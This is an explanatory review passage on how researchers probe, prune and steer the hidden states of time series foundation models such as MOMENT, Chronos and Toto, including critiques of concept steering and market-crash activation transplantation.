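# Interpreting and steering the internal representations of time series foundation models

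## Time series foundation models and the tools for looking inside them

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as hourly electricity demand or the daily sales of a shop. Forecasters have traditionally fitted a separate model to each series or dataset. A time series foundation model (TSFM) is a large neural network pretrained on many series from many fields so that it can forecast series that were not in its training data without retraining, which is called zero-shot forecasting. TimeGPT, TimesFM and Chronos established the approach in 2023 and 2024. Later models added joint forecasting of several related series, and *Time Flies When You Parallelise* (2026) notes that the largest have billions of parameters.

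A classical method such as exponential smoothing has a few named parameters (a level, a slope, a seasonal pattern), and an analyst can tell from them why its forecast rises. A TSFM's parameters have no such names, and if the network represents a trend or a daily cycle, it does so in the long vectors it computes between input and forecast. Interpretability researchers read those vectors, alter them, and check the effect on the forecast. What they can learn depends a good deal on how the software processes the series before it enters the network and how it processes the network's output.

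### One series, from input to forecast

Suppose a shop sells 200 items a day on average, with a standard deviation of 50, and has records for the last 512 days. The software first normalises the series. One recipe, which *Time Flies When You Parallelise* gives for its own ci-proto models, subtracts the mean μ, divides by the standard deviation σ and applies the inverse hyperbolic sine:

x̃ = arcsinh((x − μ) / σ)

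A day with 250 sales becomes arcsinh(1), or about 0.88. The function leaves small values almost unchanged and compresses large ones logarithmically, so one extreme day does not dominate the rest. In *Toto 2.0*, Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (2026) use the same function because their company, Datadog, collects server metrics that can range from tens to millions of requests per second.

Next the software cuts the normalised series into patches, short runs of consecutive values that the model reads as single tokens. With patches of 32 values, 512 days give 16 tokens. A small network turns each patch into a vector of several hundred numbers or more, and a stack of layers then updates the 16 vectors one layer at a time. Most TSFMs use transformer layers, whose attention mechanism computes weights for pairs of tokens and uses them to mix information between tokens. *Foundation Models for Time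 Series* (Kottapalli, Jain and colleagues, 2025) explains that attention links distant moments directly instead of through every step in between.

For TimesFM-2.5, a model from Google, *Pretrained Time-Series Foundation Models for Financial Return Forecasting* (2026) sets out the path in three equations. Leaving out the bookkeeping for missing values, they are:

t_j = InputBlock(y_j) + PE_j

o_j = Transformer(t_1, …, t_j)

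next h values = OutputBlock(o_j)

Here y_j is the j-th patch, PE_j is a vector that encodes its position, and o_j is the last layer's output for that patch. The forecast length h can exceed the patch length, so long forecasts take fewer steps. Finally, the software reverses the normalisation. In the shop example, without the arcsinh step, it multiplies the output by 50 and adds 200.

### Bins and patches

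Chronos-T5, the first generation of Amazon's Chronos models, turns each value into its own token instead of grouping values into patches. Ansari, Stella and colleagues (2024) chose this design in *Chronos* because they wanted to train an ordinary language model on time series with as few changes as possible. The model divides each value by s, the mean absolute value of the history, and sorts the result into one of B equally spaced bins. The bin's number is the token. In the shop, s is 200, so a day with 250 sales becomes 1.25 before binning.

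The default bins cover roughly −15s to 15s and lie 30s/(B − 1) apart, according to *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025). With 3,001 bins, a number chosen here for easy arithmetic, neighbouring bins would represent sales 2 items apart, and the model could not forecast more than 3,000 sales a day, however steeply the series was climbing. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that this makes strong trends a problem in principle. The model produces a probability for each bin, samples a bin, appends its value to the series and repeats. Many such runs give a spread of possible futures. In training, the loss depends only on the probability the model gives the correct bin, so it is the same whether the remaining probability falls on neighbouring bins or distant ones. Chronos-T5 also receives no calendar information and has to infer a weekly cycle from the values alone.

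The choice between bins and patches affects what a hidden vector can represent. In Chronos-T5, a token's vector starts out holding a single value, and it can represent a slope or a cycle only after attention has combined several tokens. A patch contains several values, so its vector can represent a slope from the start. Toto 1.0, described in *This Time is Different* (Cohen, Khwaja and colleagues, 2025), maps each patch of 64 values linearly to a vector of 768 numbers. Such a map can preserve all the information in the patch, and if it does, every linear property of the normalised patch is also a linear property of the vector that enters the first layer.

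### Encoders, decoders and training tasks

In an encoder, each token can use information from all the others, both earlier and later. In a decoder-only model, a token can use only itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token reflects the whole history. The hidden vector for the third patch can therefore contain information about a level shift in the tenth patch if the model is an encoder, but not if it is decoder-only. An encoder-decoder model processes the history with an encoder and generates the forecast with a decoder.

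The training task also varies. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (Za'ter and Hodge, 2026) describes MOMENT as an encoder that learns to reconstruct hidden patches, often with visible values on both sides of the gap. Forecasting models learn to continue a series without seeing any future values. A vector that helps to fill a gap may not help to extrapolate, so results from MOMENT may not carry over to forecasters. Newer models narrow this difference. Khwaja and colleagues train Toto 2.0 on series with masked stretches, then append masked patches for the future, which the model fills in all at once.

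The table compares the main families. Its information comes from the model overview in *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (Yu, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025), the description of Chronos-Bolt in *Decouple to Reuse* (2026), and the developers' own accounts.

| Model | Token | Design | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-T5 | one binned value | encoder-decoder | sampled values, one step at a time |
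| Chronos-Bolt | patch | encoder-decoder | quantiles for many steps at once |
| Chronos-2 | patch | encoder-only | quantiles for many steps at once |
| MOMENT | patch | encoder-only | reconstructed patches |
| Moirai 1.0 and 1.1 | patch | encoder-only | mixture distribution |
| Moirai-2.0 | patch | decoder-only | quantiles |
| TimesFM-2.5 | patch | decoder-only | quantiles, patch by patch |
| TimesFM-3 | patch of 32 | decoder-only | nine quantiles, whole horizon at once |
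| Toto 1.0 | patch of 64 | decoder-only | mixture distribution, patch by patch |
| Toto 2.0 | patch of 32 | decoder-only | nine quantiles, whole horizon at once |

In November 2026, the current time series foundation models included Chronos-2, TimesFM-3, Toto 2.0, Moirai-2.0, TiRex-2 and Timestral, which Mistral AI announced in October. Chronos-2 has 120 million parameters (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, *Chronos-2*, 2026). TimesFM-3, which Google released on 31 August, has 330 million (Jain and Sen, *TimesFM-3*, 2026), and Toto 2.0 comes in five sizes from 4 million to 2.5 billion. Much interpretability work has used older releases such as MOMENT, Chronos-T5 and Chronos-Bolt. Not all the new models are transformers. TiRex-2 and ci-proto process time with recurrent layers, which have hidden vectors to read but no attention heads along the time axis to remove.

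### What normalisation takes away

Three shops have sales with exactly the same shape. Shop A averages 200 with a standard deviation of 50, shop B averages 20,000 with a standard deviation of 5,000, and shop C averages 2,000 with a standard deviation of 50. After a model's software subtracts each series' mean and divides by its standard deviation, the three series are identical, so their activations are the same at every layer. The normalised input no longer contains the level or scale. The software restores both at the output by reversing the normalisation, so a forecast at the right level is not evidence that the network represents the level.

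Chronos-T5 removes less because it only divides by the mean absolute value and subtracts nothing. A day one standard deviation above average becomes 1.25 in shops A and B but 1.025 in shop C. This scaling removes the absolute scale but keeps the size of the fluctuations relative to the level.

Toto 1.0 normalises each patch with a running mean and standard deviation, computed from the values up to the end of that patch. A decoder-only model learns by predicting each next patch, so normalising with a mean over the whole series would leak later values into earlier patches. The original TimesFM avoided this leak by normalising everything with the statistics of the first patch, but Cohen and colleagues found that method unsuitable for series whose level wanders. During training, Toto also bounds the running scale using the whole series, which allows a small amount of later information in. After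 a jump in level, the same raw value is therefore high relative to the statistics of the first patches but ordinary relative to those of later patches, once the running mean has caught up.

Preprocessing can remove even the trend before the first layer. According to *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), TimesFM-3 fits and removes a straight line from strongly trending inputs, and the software around ci-proto replaces strongly trending series with their day-to-day differences, then sums the forecast differences to recover the level of the series. A researcher who looked for the slope of such a series in the network's vectors might find little, although the final forecast still rises. Normalisation also determines how large an intervention's effect is in the original units. An edit that raises the forecast by 0.5 standardised units adds 25 sales a day in shop A and 2,500 in shop B.

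### Scoring a forecast

The mean squared error (MSE) of a point forecast is the average of (forecast − outcome)² over the forecast steps. Its units are the square of the data's units, and large errors dominate it. Researchers also use MSE to measure how much an altered forecast differs from the original.

For a forecast that consists of a distribution, the standard score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast and y is the outcome, then

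CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where E denotes the average. Lower is better. Take a forecast with two equally likely samples, 8 and 12, and an outcome of 10. Both samples miss by 2, so the first term is 2. The four ordered pairs of draws differ by 0, 4, 4 and 0, which averages to 2, and half of that is 1. The CRPS is 2 − 1 = 1. The mean of this forecast is exactly right and has a squared error of zero; the CRPS still charges for the spread. When the forecast is a single value, the second term vanishes and the CRPS is the absolute error.

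The CRPS is in the same units as the data, so the score of 1 above, for a shop that counts single items, becomes 1/12 if the shop counts in dozens. An average over unscaled series mostly reflects whichever series has the largest numbers. Benchmarks therefore rescale the scores. On GIFT-Eval, a set of 97 forecasting tasks, evaluators divide each score by that of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the last season (*Chronicle*, 2026). *Chronicle* treats the benchmark's weighted quantile loss as equivalent to the CRPS. The CRPS is twice the quantile loss averaged over all quantile levels, so it can only be approximated for a model that outputs nine levels.

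### Reading and changing hidden states

Saliency maps, a common way to explain neural networks, attribute a forecast to parts of the input, such as the days it depends on most. Researchers apply probes, steering and the field's other tools to the vectors the model computes between the input and the forecast, to learn what those vectors represent and how they affect the forecast.

A token's hidden state, or activation, is the vector that the model holds for that token after a given layer. Each transformer layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives, so h_new = h_old + update. The running sum that passes from layer to layer is called the residual stream. Whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

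Much of the research assumes that a concept, such as trend, periodicity or another nameable property of a series, corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. To estimate the direction for an upward trend, a researcher can subtract the average hidden state of many flat series from that of many rising series. If the assumption holds, the dot product of a hidden state with this direction measures how strongly the trend is present in that state. The assumption is more plausible for some concepts than others. The period of a cycle, for example, can take a range of values, and the hidden states for those values may lie along a curve instead of a line.

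A network may also represent more features than its hidden state has dimensions. A hidden state of 768 numbers has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but the network could store more features by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. For example, a plane has two dimensions but can hold three directions at 120 degrees to one another. Whenever one of the three features is active, it also registers on the other two at minus half its strength. This interference matters little as long as few features are active at the same time.

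A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that predicts a concept from a model's hidden state h, using a formula such as w·h + b. Researchers train the probe while keeping the model's parameters fixed, then test it on held-out series. They should compare its accuracy with that of an input baseline, a predictor that uses only the raw series or simple statistics of it.

Steering changes the hidden state h while the model is computing a forecast. The researcher adds a direction v, multiplied by a steering strength λ, so that h becomes h + λv, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. The result depends on λ and on which layer and tokens are steered. A related intervention, the transplant, replaces a hidden state with one that the model computed for another series, or blends the two.

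In ablation, the researcher removes or zeroes an attention head, a layer or a feature and measures how the forecast changes. To erase a concept, the researcher subtracts from each hidden state its component along the concept's direction. The results can be misleading. A forecast may get worse because later layers receive vectors unlike any they received in training, or stay accurate because another part of the network does the same job as the part removed.

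For the methods so far, someone has to choose the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions d_1, d_2, … from the hidden states themselves, and rewrites each state as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ b + a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + …

Here b is a fixed offset and almost all the strengths a_i are zero; one common variant keeps only the k largest. A feature is a dictionary direction together with its activation strength. The dictionary usually holds more directions than the hidden state has dimensions, because the aim is to separate features in superposition. The SAE does not label the features, so researchers do this afterwards, typically from the series that activate each feature most.

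### Presence, use and control

These tools support claims of different strength. For example, a model might forecast hourly electricity demand that has a 24-hour cycle. If a probe can distinguish a 24-hour period from a 12-hour one using the model's hidden states, those states contain information about the period. The model uses that information if erasing it worsens the forecast of the cycle more than erasing an unrelated direction of similar size does. The strongest claim is that changing the information changes the forecast as intended. If a researcher edits the states from a 24-hour to a 12-hour period, the forecast should repeat every 12 hours but keep its level and amplitude.

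A probe can find properties that no later layer uses, because a patch embedding can preserve nearly everything about the input. Even when the model does use a direction, erasing it can ruin a forecast although steering along it cannot reliably change the forecast from one period to another. A forecast that changes under steering is also weak evidence on its own, because almost any direction will change it if λ is large enough. Researchers therefore need to compare the change they obtained with the change that the edited concept implies.

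## Locating trend and periodicity in MOMENT and Chronos, and adding them to forecasts

To find a concept such as periodicity inside a model, a researcher needs some series that have it and some that lack it. In a short workshop paper, *Unveiling and Manipulating Concepts in Time Series Foundation Models*, Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2024) generated 1,024 flat lines and sine waves and located the difference between them in MOMENT's hidden states. When they added that difference to the hidden states of a flat line, MOMENT output a wave. The group extended the method to trends and to Chronos in a longer study, *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models* (2024), where they also compared the models' layers and removed some that looked redundant. They presented the final version at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025.

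### The synthetic series

The series in the longer study all follow one formula:

y(t) = a sin(2πt / P) + mt + b

Here a is the amplitude of the cycle, P its period, m the slope and b the intercept. When a = 0, the series is a straight line. In principle, all four parameters are drawn from uniform distributions. In the listed ranges, the intercept lies between −30 and 30, and the slope is zero, between 0.5 and 1 (rising), or between −1 and −0.5 (falling). However, every sinusoid listed has an amplitude of 50 and a period of 128, so the comparisons of high with low amplitude and of high with low periodicity must have used other settings.

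Normalisation removes most of the remaining variety. MOMENT's software standardises each series, so a flat line at 20 and a flat line at −5 both become a row of zeros. A sinusoid with amplitude 50 has, over whole cycles, a mean of b and a standard deviation of 50/√2, or about 35.4, so it becomes √2 sin(2πt/128) whatever the value of b. Every rising line becomes the same ramp from about −1.73 to 1.73. If the dataset used the listed ranges without noise, MOMENT received the same flat line, sinusoid and ramp each time, and only series with both a cycle and a trend would differ in shape. The workshop paper's recipe includes random noise, which would add some variation within each class.

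### Where the concepts separate

For every layer and every token, Wiliński and colleagues trained a separate linear probe to tell two classes apart, for example constant series (c) and sinusoids (s). They chose the probe's weights to maximise Fisher's linear discriminant ratio (LDR):

LDR = (μ_s − μ_c)² / (σ_s² + σ_c²)

The μ's are the class means and the σ²'s are the variances within each class. Suppose the probe's output averages 1 for constant series and 5 for sinusoids, with a variance of 1 in each class. The ratio is then 16/2 = 8. If both variances rise to 4, the classes overlap more and the ratio falls to 2.

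After training, the authors computed the ratio again for each layer and token, rescaled the values to run from 0 to 1, and drew them as heat maps. Two choices make the maps hard to read as measurements. The rescaling gives every map a brightest cell, even if the concept hardly separates anywhere, so colours cannot be compared between concepts. The authors also grouped the series by the class the probe predicted instead of the true class, which can produce a high ratio even when there are no real classes. For example, splitting a single bell-shaped cloud of points at its centre gives two groups with a ratio of about 3.5.

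In the workshop paper, the separation between constant and sinusoidal series grew through MOMENT-Large and peaked at layer 18 of 24. The longer study covers more concepts, whose positions differ. Distinguishing constant from sinusoidal series required considering the whole series, while rising and falling trends separated at the first and last patches.

The input offers a simple explanation for the trend result. After normalisation, a rising line runs from about −1.73 to 1.73, and a falling line does the reverse, so the two are about 3.5 units apart at either end and cross in the middle. A predictor given only the first few normalised values would separate them perfectly. The study doesn't include this baseline, so its map for trends may reflect the shape of the series more than anything the network computed. In an encoder such as MOMENT, attention gives the middle tokens access to both ends,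 so they could also acquire the trend's direction. Finding the direction there would be more informative than finding separation at the ends.

The authors found no place where MOMENT distinguishes high from low amplitudes, and they suggest normalisation as the reason. Normalisation would explain this, because it turns pure sinusoids with amplitudes 10 and 50 into the same series, √2 sin(2πt/P), so no probe could separate them. Amplitude could survive only relative to something else in the series, such as a trend or noise.

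### Similar layers and block-wise pruning

The probes locate a concept in a layer, but they do not reveal how much one layer differs from the next. For that, Wiliński and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA) with a linear kernel:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y contain the hidden states of two layers for the same series, with one row per series. Each column has a mean of zero, and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA lies between 0 and 1. When each layer has only one dimension, CKA is the squared correlation between the layers' values. For example, if three series have values −1, 0, 1 in one layer and −2, 0, 2 in the other, CKA is 4² / (2 × 8) = 1. If the second layer's values are 1, −2, 1 instead, CKA is 0. CKA therefore measures how similarly the layers arrange the series relative to one another, regardless of overall scale.

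In the large models, heat maps of CKA between all pairs of layers contain bright squares where neighbouring layers have similar representations. These blocks were identified by eye. In MOMENT-Large they cover layers 1–5, 9–18 and 19–23, so the workshop paper's peak at layer 18 falls at the end of the longest block. In Chronos-Large they cover layers 1–4, 5–9, 10–13 and 15–22. Cosine similarity and SVCCA gave similar patterns. The blocks did not grow predictably with model size. Moirai's small and base versions resemble each other apart from their last layers, while the large version divides into two blocks, one covering about a third of the layers and the other the rest.

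Some similarity between neighbouring layers is expected, because each layer only adds an update to the residual stream. A small update can still matter to the forecast. The paper tests whether it does by keeping the first and last layers of each block and setting the weights of those in between to zero, so that the hidden state passes through unchanged. In MOMENT's last block, for example, this pruning removes layers 20, 21 and 22. Pruning every block removes 14 of MOMENT's 24 layers and 13 of the 24 in the Chronos encoder.

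The table shows selected results with all blocks pruned. Lower values are better throughout. MASE, the mean absolute scaled error, divides the forecast's error by that of a naive forecast.

| Model, task and measure | Dataset | Original | Pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOMENT, fine-tuned forecasting (MSE) | ETTh1, hourly transformer data | 0.385 | 0.388 |
| | ETTh2, hourly transformer data | 0.287 | 0.296 |
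| | ILI, influenza-like illness | 3.260 | 2.981 |
| MOMENT, zero-shot imputation (MSE) | ETTh1 | 0.371 | 0.673 |
| | Electricity | 0.250 | 0.819 |
| | Traffic | 0.790 | 1.633 |
| Chronos-Large, zero-shot forecasting (MASE) | ERCOT, electricity load | 0.627 | 1.281 |
| | Australian electricity | 1.427 | 2.593 |
| | M4 yearly | 3.559 | 3.359 |
| | Exchange rates | 2.310 | 1.713 |

After fine-tuning, the pruned MOMENT performs nearly as well as the full model, and better on ILI. But fine-tuning lets the remaining layers learn to do what the removed ones did, so this result shows that a smaller network can learn the task, not that the removed layers did nothing. The reported scores are also the best test-set results from three epochs of training, so small differences between the two versions mean little.

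Without fine-tuning, pruning often increases error substantially. It more than triples MOMENT's error on the electricity data, and pruning the long middle block alone causes most of that increase, giving an MSE of 0.757. Pruning only the last block does much less harm. The paper reports that it lowered the mean absolute error on five of nine datasets, although for two of them, ETTh2 and ETTm1, the published values with and without pruning are the same to three decimals. Similar layers are therefore not interchangeable, at least in the middle of MOMENT.

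Pruning all blocks sharply raises Chronos's errors on hourly and other high-frequency series, many of which have strong daily or weekly cycles, and slightly lowers them on most of the yearly datasets. The removed layers may help forecast cycles, but the datasets also differ in many other ways. Removing layers or heads one at a time tests this more precisely.

Among other tasks, pruning hurt anomaly detection more than classification. MOMENT's mean accuracy across 91 classification datasets fell only from 79.4% to 78.1%, but in anomaly detection, the adjusted best F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by 0.21 on average. Pruning reduced MOMENT's estimated size in memory from 1,302 to 616 megabytes, but its inference time went only from 20.9 to 19.8 milliseconds, probably because the software still multiplies by the zeroed weights.

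### Building a steering matrix

To add a concept, Wiliński and colleagues take the median hidden state of each class at every layer and subtract one from the other. For periodicity, the steering vector at layer i is

S_i = M_i,sine − M_i,constant

While the model processes a new series, they change the hidden state at each layer:

h_i ← h_i + λS_i

S_i contains a separate vector for each token, and the vectors for all layers together form a "steering matrix". Instead of medians, the workshop version used medoids, where a medoid is the member of a class closest to the others.

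As a two-dimensional example, suppose three constant series have hidden states (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, −1), and three sinusoids have (2, 4), (3, 5) and (7, 3). The medians of each coordinate are (2, 0) and (3, 4), so S = (1, 4). Adding λS moves a new constant series at (2.5, 0.5) to (3.5, 4.5) when λ = 1, which is among the sinusoids. With λ = 0.1 it reaches only (2.6, 0.9). With λ = 2 it reaches (4.5, 8.5), where its second coordinate is well above that of any sinusoid. With means instead of medians, the outlying 7 would change S to (2, 4).

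The authors combine two concepts with a weight β:

S = βS_trend + (1 − β)S_sine

Suppose the trend vector in the same example is (3, 0). With β = 0.5, the combined vector is the sum of half of each vector, (2, 2). In the study, β = 0 added a cycle to a constant series, β = 1 added a rising trend, and β = 0.5 added both. If the two directions act independently, the slope of the trend and the amplitude of the cycle at β = 0.5 should each be about half their full values. The study plots the combined output but does not measure either quantity.

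In the paper's experiments, MOMENT responded well to a steering strength of λ = 1, while Chronos needed λ near 0.1. The paper's general advice is to start at 1 and stay between 0.1 and 2. Below 0.1 the effect often disappeared, and above 2 the output could become meaningless. Reversing the sign of the vector reverses the change, so the vector that changes a constant series to a sinusoidal one can also change a sinusoidal series to a constant one. The method uses one matrix per concept for all inputs, while later work uses a different direction for each input.

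### What the steered outputs establish

Steering a single token did not produce the intended pattern, but steering all of them did. This is unsurprising for MOMENT, because its pretraining task is reconstruction and each token represents one patch, so changing one token's vector should mainly affect one short stretch of the output. But steering every token with its own vector also makes the result easier to obtain. If all the sinusoids have the same period and start at the same point in the cycle, the steering matrix contains a particular wave, patch by patch. MOMENT may then be decoding a wave that the researchers inserted, which would not require a general representation of periodicity.

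The forecasts from Chronos are better evidence on this point. The paper studies the Chronos encoder, which processes only the history, so the decoder has to generate the values beyond it. If a cycle continues into the forecast, the decoder has extended a pattern it obtained from the altered states. A stronger test would compare the period of the forecast with the 128-step period of the series used to make the vector. It could also check whether a vector made from a series with a different period produces that period in the forecast.

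Using medians instead of means made no visible difference. The method may be robust to this choice, but the data may also explain the result. If normalisation makes all members of a class identical, their mean and median are the same vector. Repeating the steering with several random seeds is also a weak test for MOMENT's flat lines, because a new seed changes only the intercept, which normalisation removes before the series reaches the network.

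Most of the evidence for steering consists of example plots of the output, with a moving average drawn over the raw values to reduce noise. The height of a wave in such a plot is a poor measure of the effect inside the network. To reverse the normalisation, the software multiplies the network's output by the input's standard deviation. For a perfectly flat input this is zero, so the height of the wave depends on how the software handles the zero.

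The paper also projects hidden states onto two dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In the plots, steered constant series move into the neighbourhood of the sinusoids or trends. In a dataset with two very different classes, the difference between them is usually the largest source of variation, so PCA will tend to recover it as an axis. Adding the class difference then moves a point along that axis by construction. The plots confirm that the vector points the right way, but they don't show whether later layers use the new position as they would use a real sinusoid's.

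The study plots steered output beside unsteered output, and the workshop paper also uses plots to compare steering one layer with steering all of them. The trend and sine vectors produce different outputs, which is some evidence that a vector's direction matters and not only its length. The study does not test a random vector of the same length, compare concepts at matched vector lengths, or score whether the steered series has the intended slope or period and is otherwise unchanged.

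### Heartbeats from normal to abnormal

The only quantitative steering result is on ECG5000, a dataset of electrocardiogram readings labelled normal or abnormal. The experiment used MOMENT with a support vector machine, a standard classifier, and a steering matrix computed from the difference between the class medians. When 30 heartbeats that the classifier had correctly labelled normal were steered, it labelled all 30 abnormal.

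This extends the method to real data, and a result of 30 out of 30 is clear, although with a sample of that size the true failure rate could still be close to 10%. How much the result shows depends on the classifier's input. If the classifier read the steered hidden states, as the set-up suggests, the result follows almost directly from the method. Steering changes the score of a linear classifier, w·h + c, by λw·S. Since S connects the middle of one class to the middle of the other, and the classifier separates those classes well, this change is about as large as the gap between their typical scores. Nearly every normal heartbeat should therefore cross the boundary.

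A more demanding test would be to reconstruct the steered heartbeat as a time series with MOMENT, then give it to a classifier trained on raw recordings or to a cardiologist. This would also show whether the steered heartbeat resembles a real arrhythmia or only differs from a normal beat. Wiliński and colleagues suggest using steering to generate additional training data and to adjust vital signs for new treatments, and both uses depend on the waveform itself.

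### The objection that steering leaves the normal range

Adding a large vector can push hidden states outside the range that real series produce. The later layers were not trained on such states, so a change in their output may have little to do with how the model normally processes the concept. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge this problem for λ above 2, where they say activations leave their typical distribution.

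For a single layer with λ = 1, the objection is fairly weak, because a difference between class medians is by definition as long as the distance between typical members of the two classes. The objection is stronger when all layers are steered, because the additions can accumulate. Suppose the addition at layer 1 moves a flat line's state exactly to the sinusoids' median. If layer 2 then treats it as a sinusoid, its output is already displaced by S_2. Adding S_2 again makes the displacement 2S_2, twice the natural difference. If layer 2 ignores the change, the displacement is S_1 + S_2, which is also too large when the two vectors are similar. Over 24 layers the excess could grow considerably, unless later layers shrink it. Even λ = 0.1 could produce a total displacement of about 2.4 times the natural difference if the vectors were nearly the same at every layer. The PCA plots show steered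 points close to the target class, which is some evidence against a large overshoot, but they cover only two dimensions, and the paper does not report how far steering moved the full hidden states.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, measured this displacement in two language models, Qwen and Llama, using a test that is a useful template for work on time series. They gave each model ten worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, followed by a new word. In a second version of the prompt, they shuffled the answers among the examples so that they no longer demonstrated the task. The difference between the hidden states in the two versions is the natural change that a steering vector would have to imitate.

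Their steering vector was the average output of selected attention heads on correct prompts, multiplied by a strength that worked well on calibration data. They added it to the shuffled prompts at one layer. For comparison, they replaced the final token's hidden state with the one from the correct prompt at that layer and every later one. Steering had 54% of the effect of this replacement in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural change. When the researchers shortened them to the natural length, the effects fell to 0.7% and 1.7%. Replacing the hidden state at only that one layer also had almost no effect.

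Shih and colleagues also compared the effective steering vectors with other vectors of the same length. In Llama, none came close to the steering vector for the right task. In Qwen, three worked at least as well as that vector: the natural change for the same prompt, the average of that change over other prompts of the same task, and the steering vector for a different task. A random vector had about a third of the steering vector's effect, so testing Qwen only against a random vector would have made the steering vector look specific to the task. The study examined one selected task and one layer in each model, so its figures can't be taken as estimates for steering in general, let alone for steering TSFMs.

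The comparison is still relevant to the choice to steer every layer. In the language models, replacing the hidden state worked at all remaining layers but not at a single layer. In MOMENT, steering all layers worked better than steering one. When researchers set or shift the hidden state at every layer up to the last, the later layers have little left to compute, and the output stage mainly decodes what the researchers put there. Steering a single early layer at its natural scale would better test whether MOMENT or Chronos uses the concept, because the remaining layers would have to turn the altered state into a trend or a cycle.

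## Imposing a market crash on a calm series in Toto and Chronos

A researcher can also record the hidden states of one event and impose their statistics on another series, instead of building a direction for trend or periodicity. In *time2time*, Sanyal, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) did this with stock market crashes to test whether a TSFM represents the concept of a crash, beyond simple patterns such as trends, and whether analysts could use that concept to simulate rare events. When they imposed a crash on a calm period, both Toto 1.0 and Chronos-T5 forecast a downturn. The paper, presented at a NeurIPS workshop, describes this as the first causal evidence that TSFMs represent such events.

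### Activation transplantation

The method, which they call activation transplantation, needs a donor series and a recipient series. The researchers run the model on the donor as far as a chosen layer. For each dimension of the hidden state, they record the mean and standard deviation over all the donor's tokens. They then run the model on the recipient up to the same layer and change every hidden state h, dimension by dimension:

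h_new = (h − μ_recipient) / (σ_recipient + ε) × σ_donor + μ_donor

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The remaining layers compute the forecast from the altered states.

Suppose that in one dimension the recipient has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, while the donor has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A recipient state of 6 is one standard deviation above the recipient's mean, so transplantation changes it to −0.5, one standard deviation above the donor's mean. Because each dimension's new mean and standard deviation come from a real series, transplantation is less likely than a large steering vector to push states out of their normal range, although the combination of values across dimensions may still be unusual.

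### Six windows of the NASDAQ-100

Sanyal and colleagues used daily closing values of the NASDAQ-100, an index of large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange. They filled weekends and holidays with the previous day's value and used six 128-day windows.

| Window | First day | Last day |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 calm | 12 March 2007 | 18 July 2007 |
| 2017 calm | 12 January 2017 | 20 May 2017 |
| 2019 calm | 1 June 2019 | 7 October 2019 |
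| 2000 crash | 31 August 2000 | 6 January 2001 |
| 2008 crash | 25 July 2008 | 30 November 2008 |
| 2020 crash | 30 January 2020 | 6 June 2020 |

They intervened at layer 8 in both models. They do not say whether this layer is in Chronos's encoder or decoder, and they plot the forecasts without stating a horizon.

The windows are 128 days long so that each fills exactly two of Toto 1.0's 64-value patches. With two patches, the only information the transplant keeps from the recipient in each dimension is which patch had the larger value, a consequence the paper does not discuss. This is because two numbers always lie one standard deviation either side of their mean. Suppose the recipient's two tokens have values of 6 and 2 in some dimension, and the donor's have −0.5 and −1.5. The transplant turns 6 into −0.5 and 2 into −1.5, which are the donor's values, and it would do the same if the recipient's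 values were 600 and 2. The transplant therefore copies the donor's values in dimensions where the donor and recipient have the same order, and swaps them where the order is opposite.

In Toto, the intervention replaces almost everything the network has computed about the calm period with what it computed about the crash. The calm series affects the forecast again only at the output, where the software restores that series' level and scale. The result should therefore resemble the model's ordinary forecast for the crash series, converted to the calm series' level and scale, whether or not the model has a concept of a crash. Converting that forecast directly, without any intervention, would have been a useful baseline.

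Chronos-T5 has one token per day, so the transplant preserves a pattern of 128 values in each dimension. The model's forecasts are a better test of the paper's hypothesis that the mean and spread of the hidden states encode the market regime.

### Did the forecast fall because of a crash or a trend?

Sanyal and colleagues report that crash statistics turned calm forecasts into sharp downturns in both models. Calm statistics moved forecasts for the crash periods towards stability, where the unmodified models had predicted a further fall. The same pair of periods produced shifts of similar size in Toto and Chronos. Transplanting the 2008 crash into 2017 also gave consistent results across four Chronos models with 8 million to 710 million parameters. The paper shows these results only as plotted forecasts with 50% and 90% prediction intervals, and does not report the size of the falls numerically.

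As a control, the transplants of calm into crash rule out the possibility that any disturbance at layer 8 lowers the forecast. They do not show whether lowering it requires a crash or only a decline. The NASDAQ-100 rose over all three calm windows and fell over the 2000 and 2008 windows, so the calm and crash donors differed in trend as well as volatility. Since Wiliński and colleagues had already added trends through hidden states, a donor with a slow, steady decline might lower the forecast just as well.

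Sanyal and colleagues could have tested this with the generator from their synthetic experiments, which simulates prices with a drift, random daily fluctuations and occasional jumps. Their calm series rise slightly and have no jumps, while their crash series have a negative drift, larger fluctuations and mostly negative jumps. One donor could combine the crash's drift with the calm series' small fluctuations and no jumps. Another could have the crash's volatility and no drift, and a third could mirror a crash, with equally large upward moves. If the first donor lowered the forecast as much as a full crash did, there would be no need to assume that the models have a concept of a crash. But Sanyal and colleagues changed drift, fluctuations and jumps together, and they did not test random statistics.

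They also compared Toto's hidden states using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones.

| Pair | Layer 1 | Layer 5 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 crash, 2017 calm | −0.311 | 0.327 | 0.741 |
| 2000 crash, 2019 calm | −0.416 | 0.240 | 0.684 |
| 2000 crash, 2008 crash | 0.193 | 0.915 | 0.968 |
| 2008 crash, 2020 crash | 0.152 | 0.882 | 0.957 |

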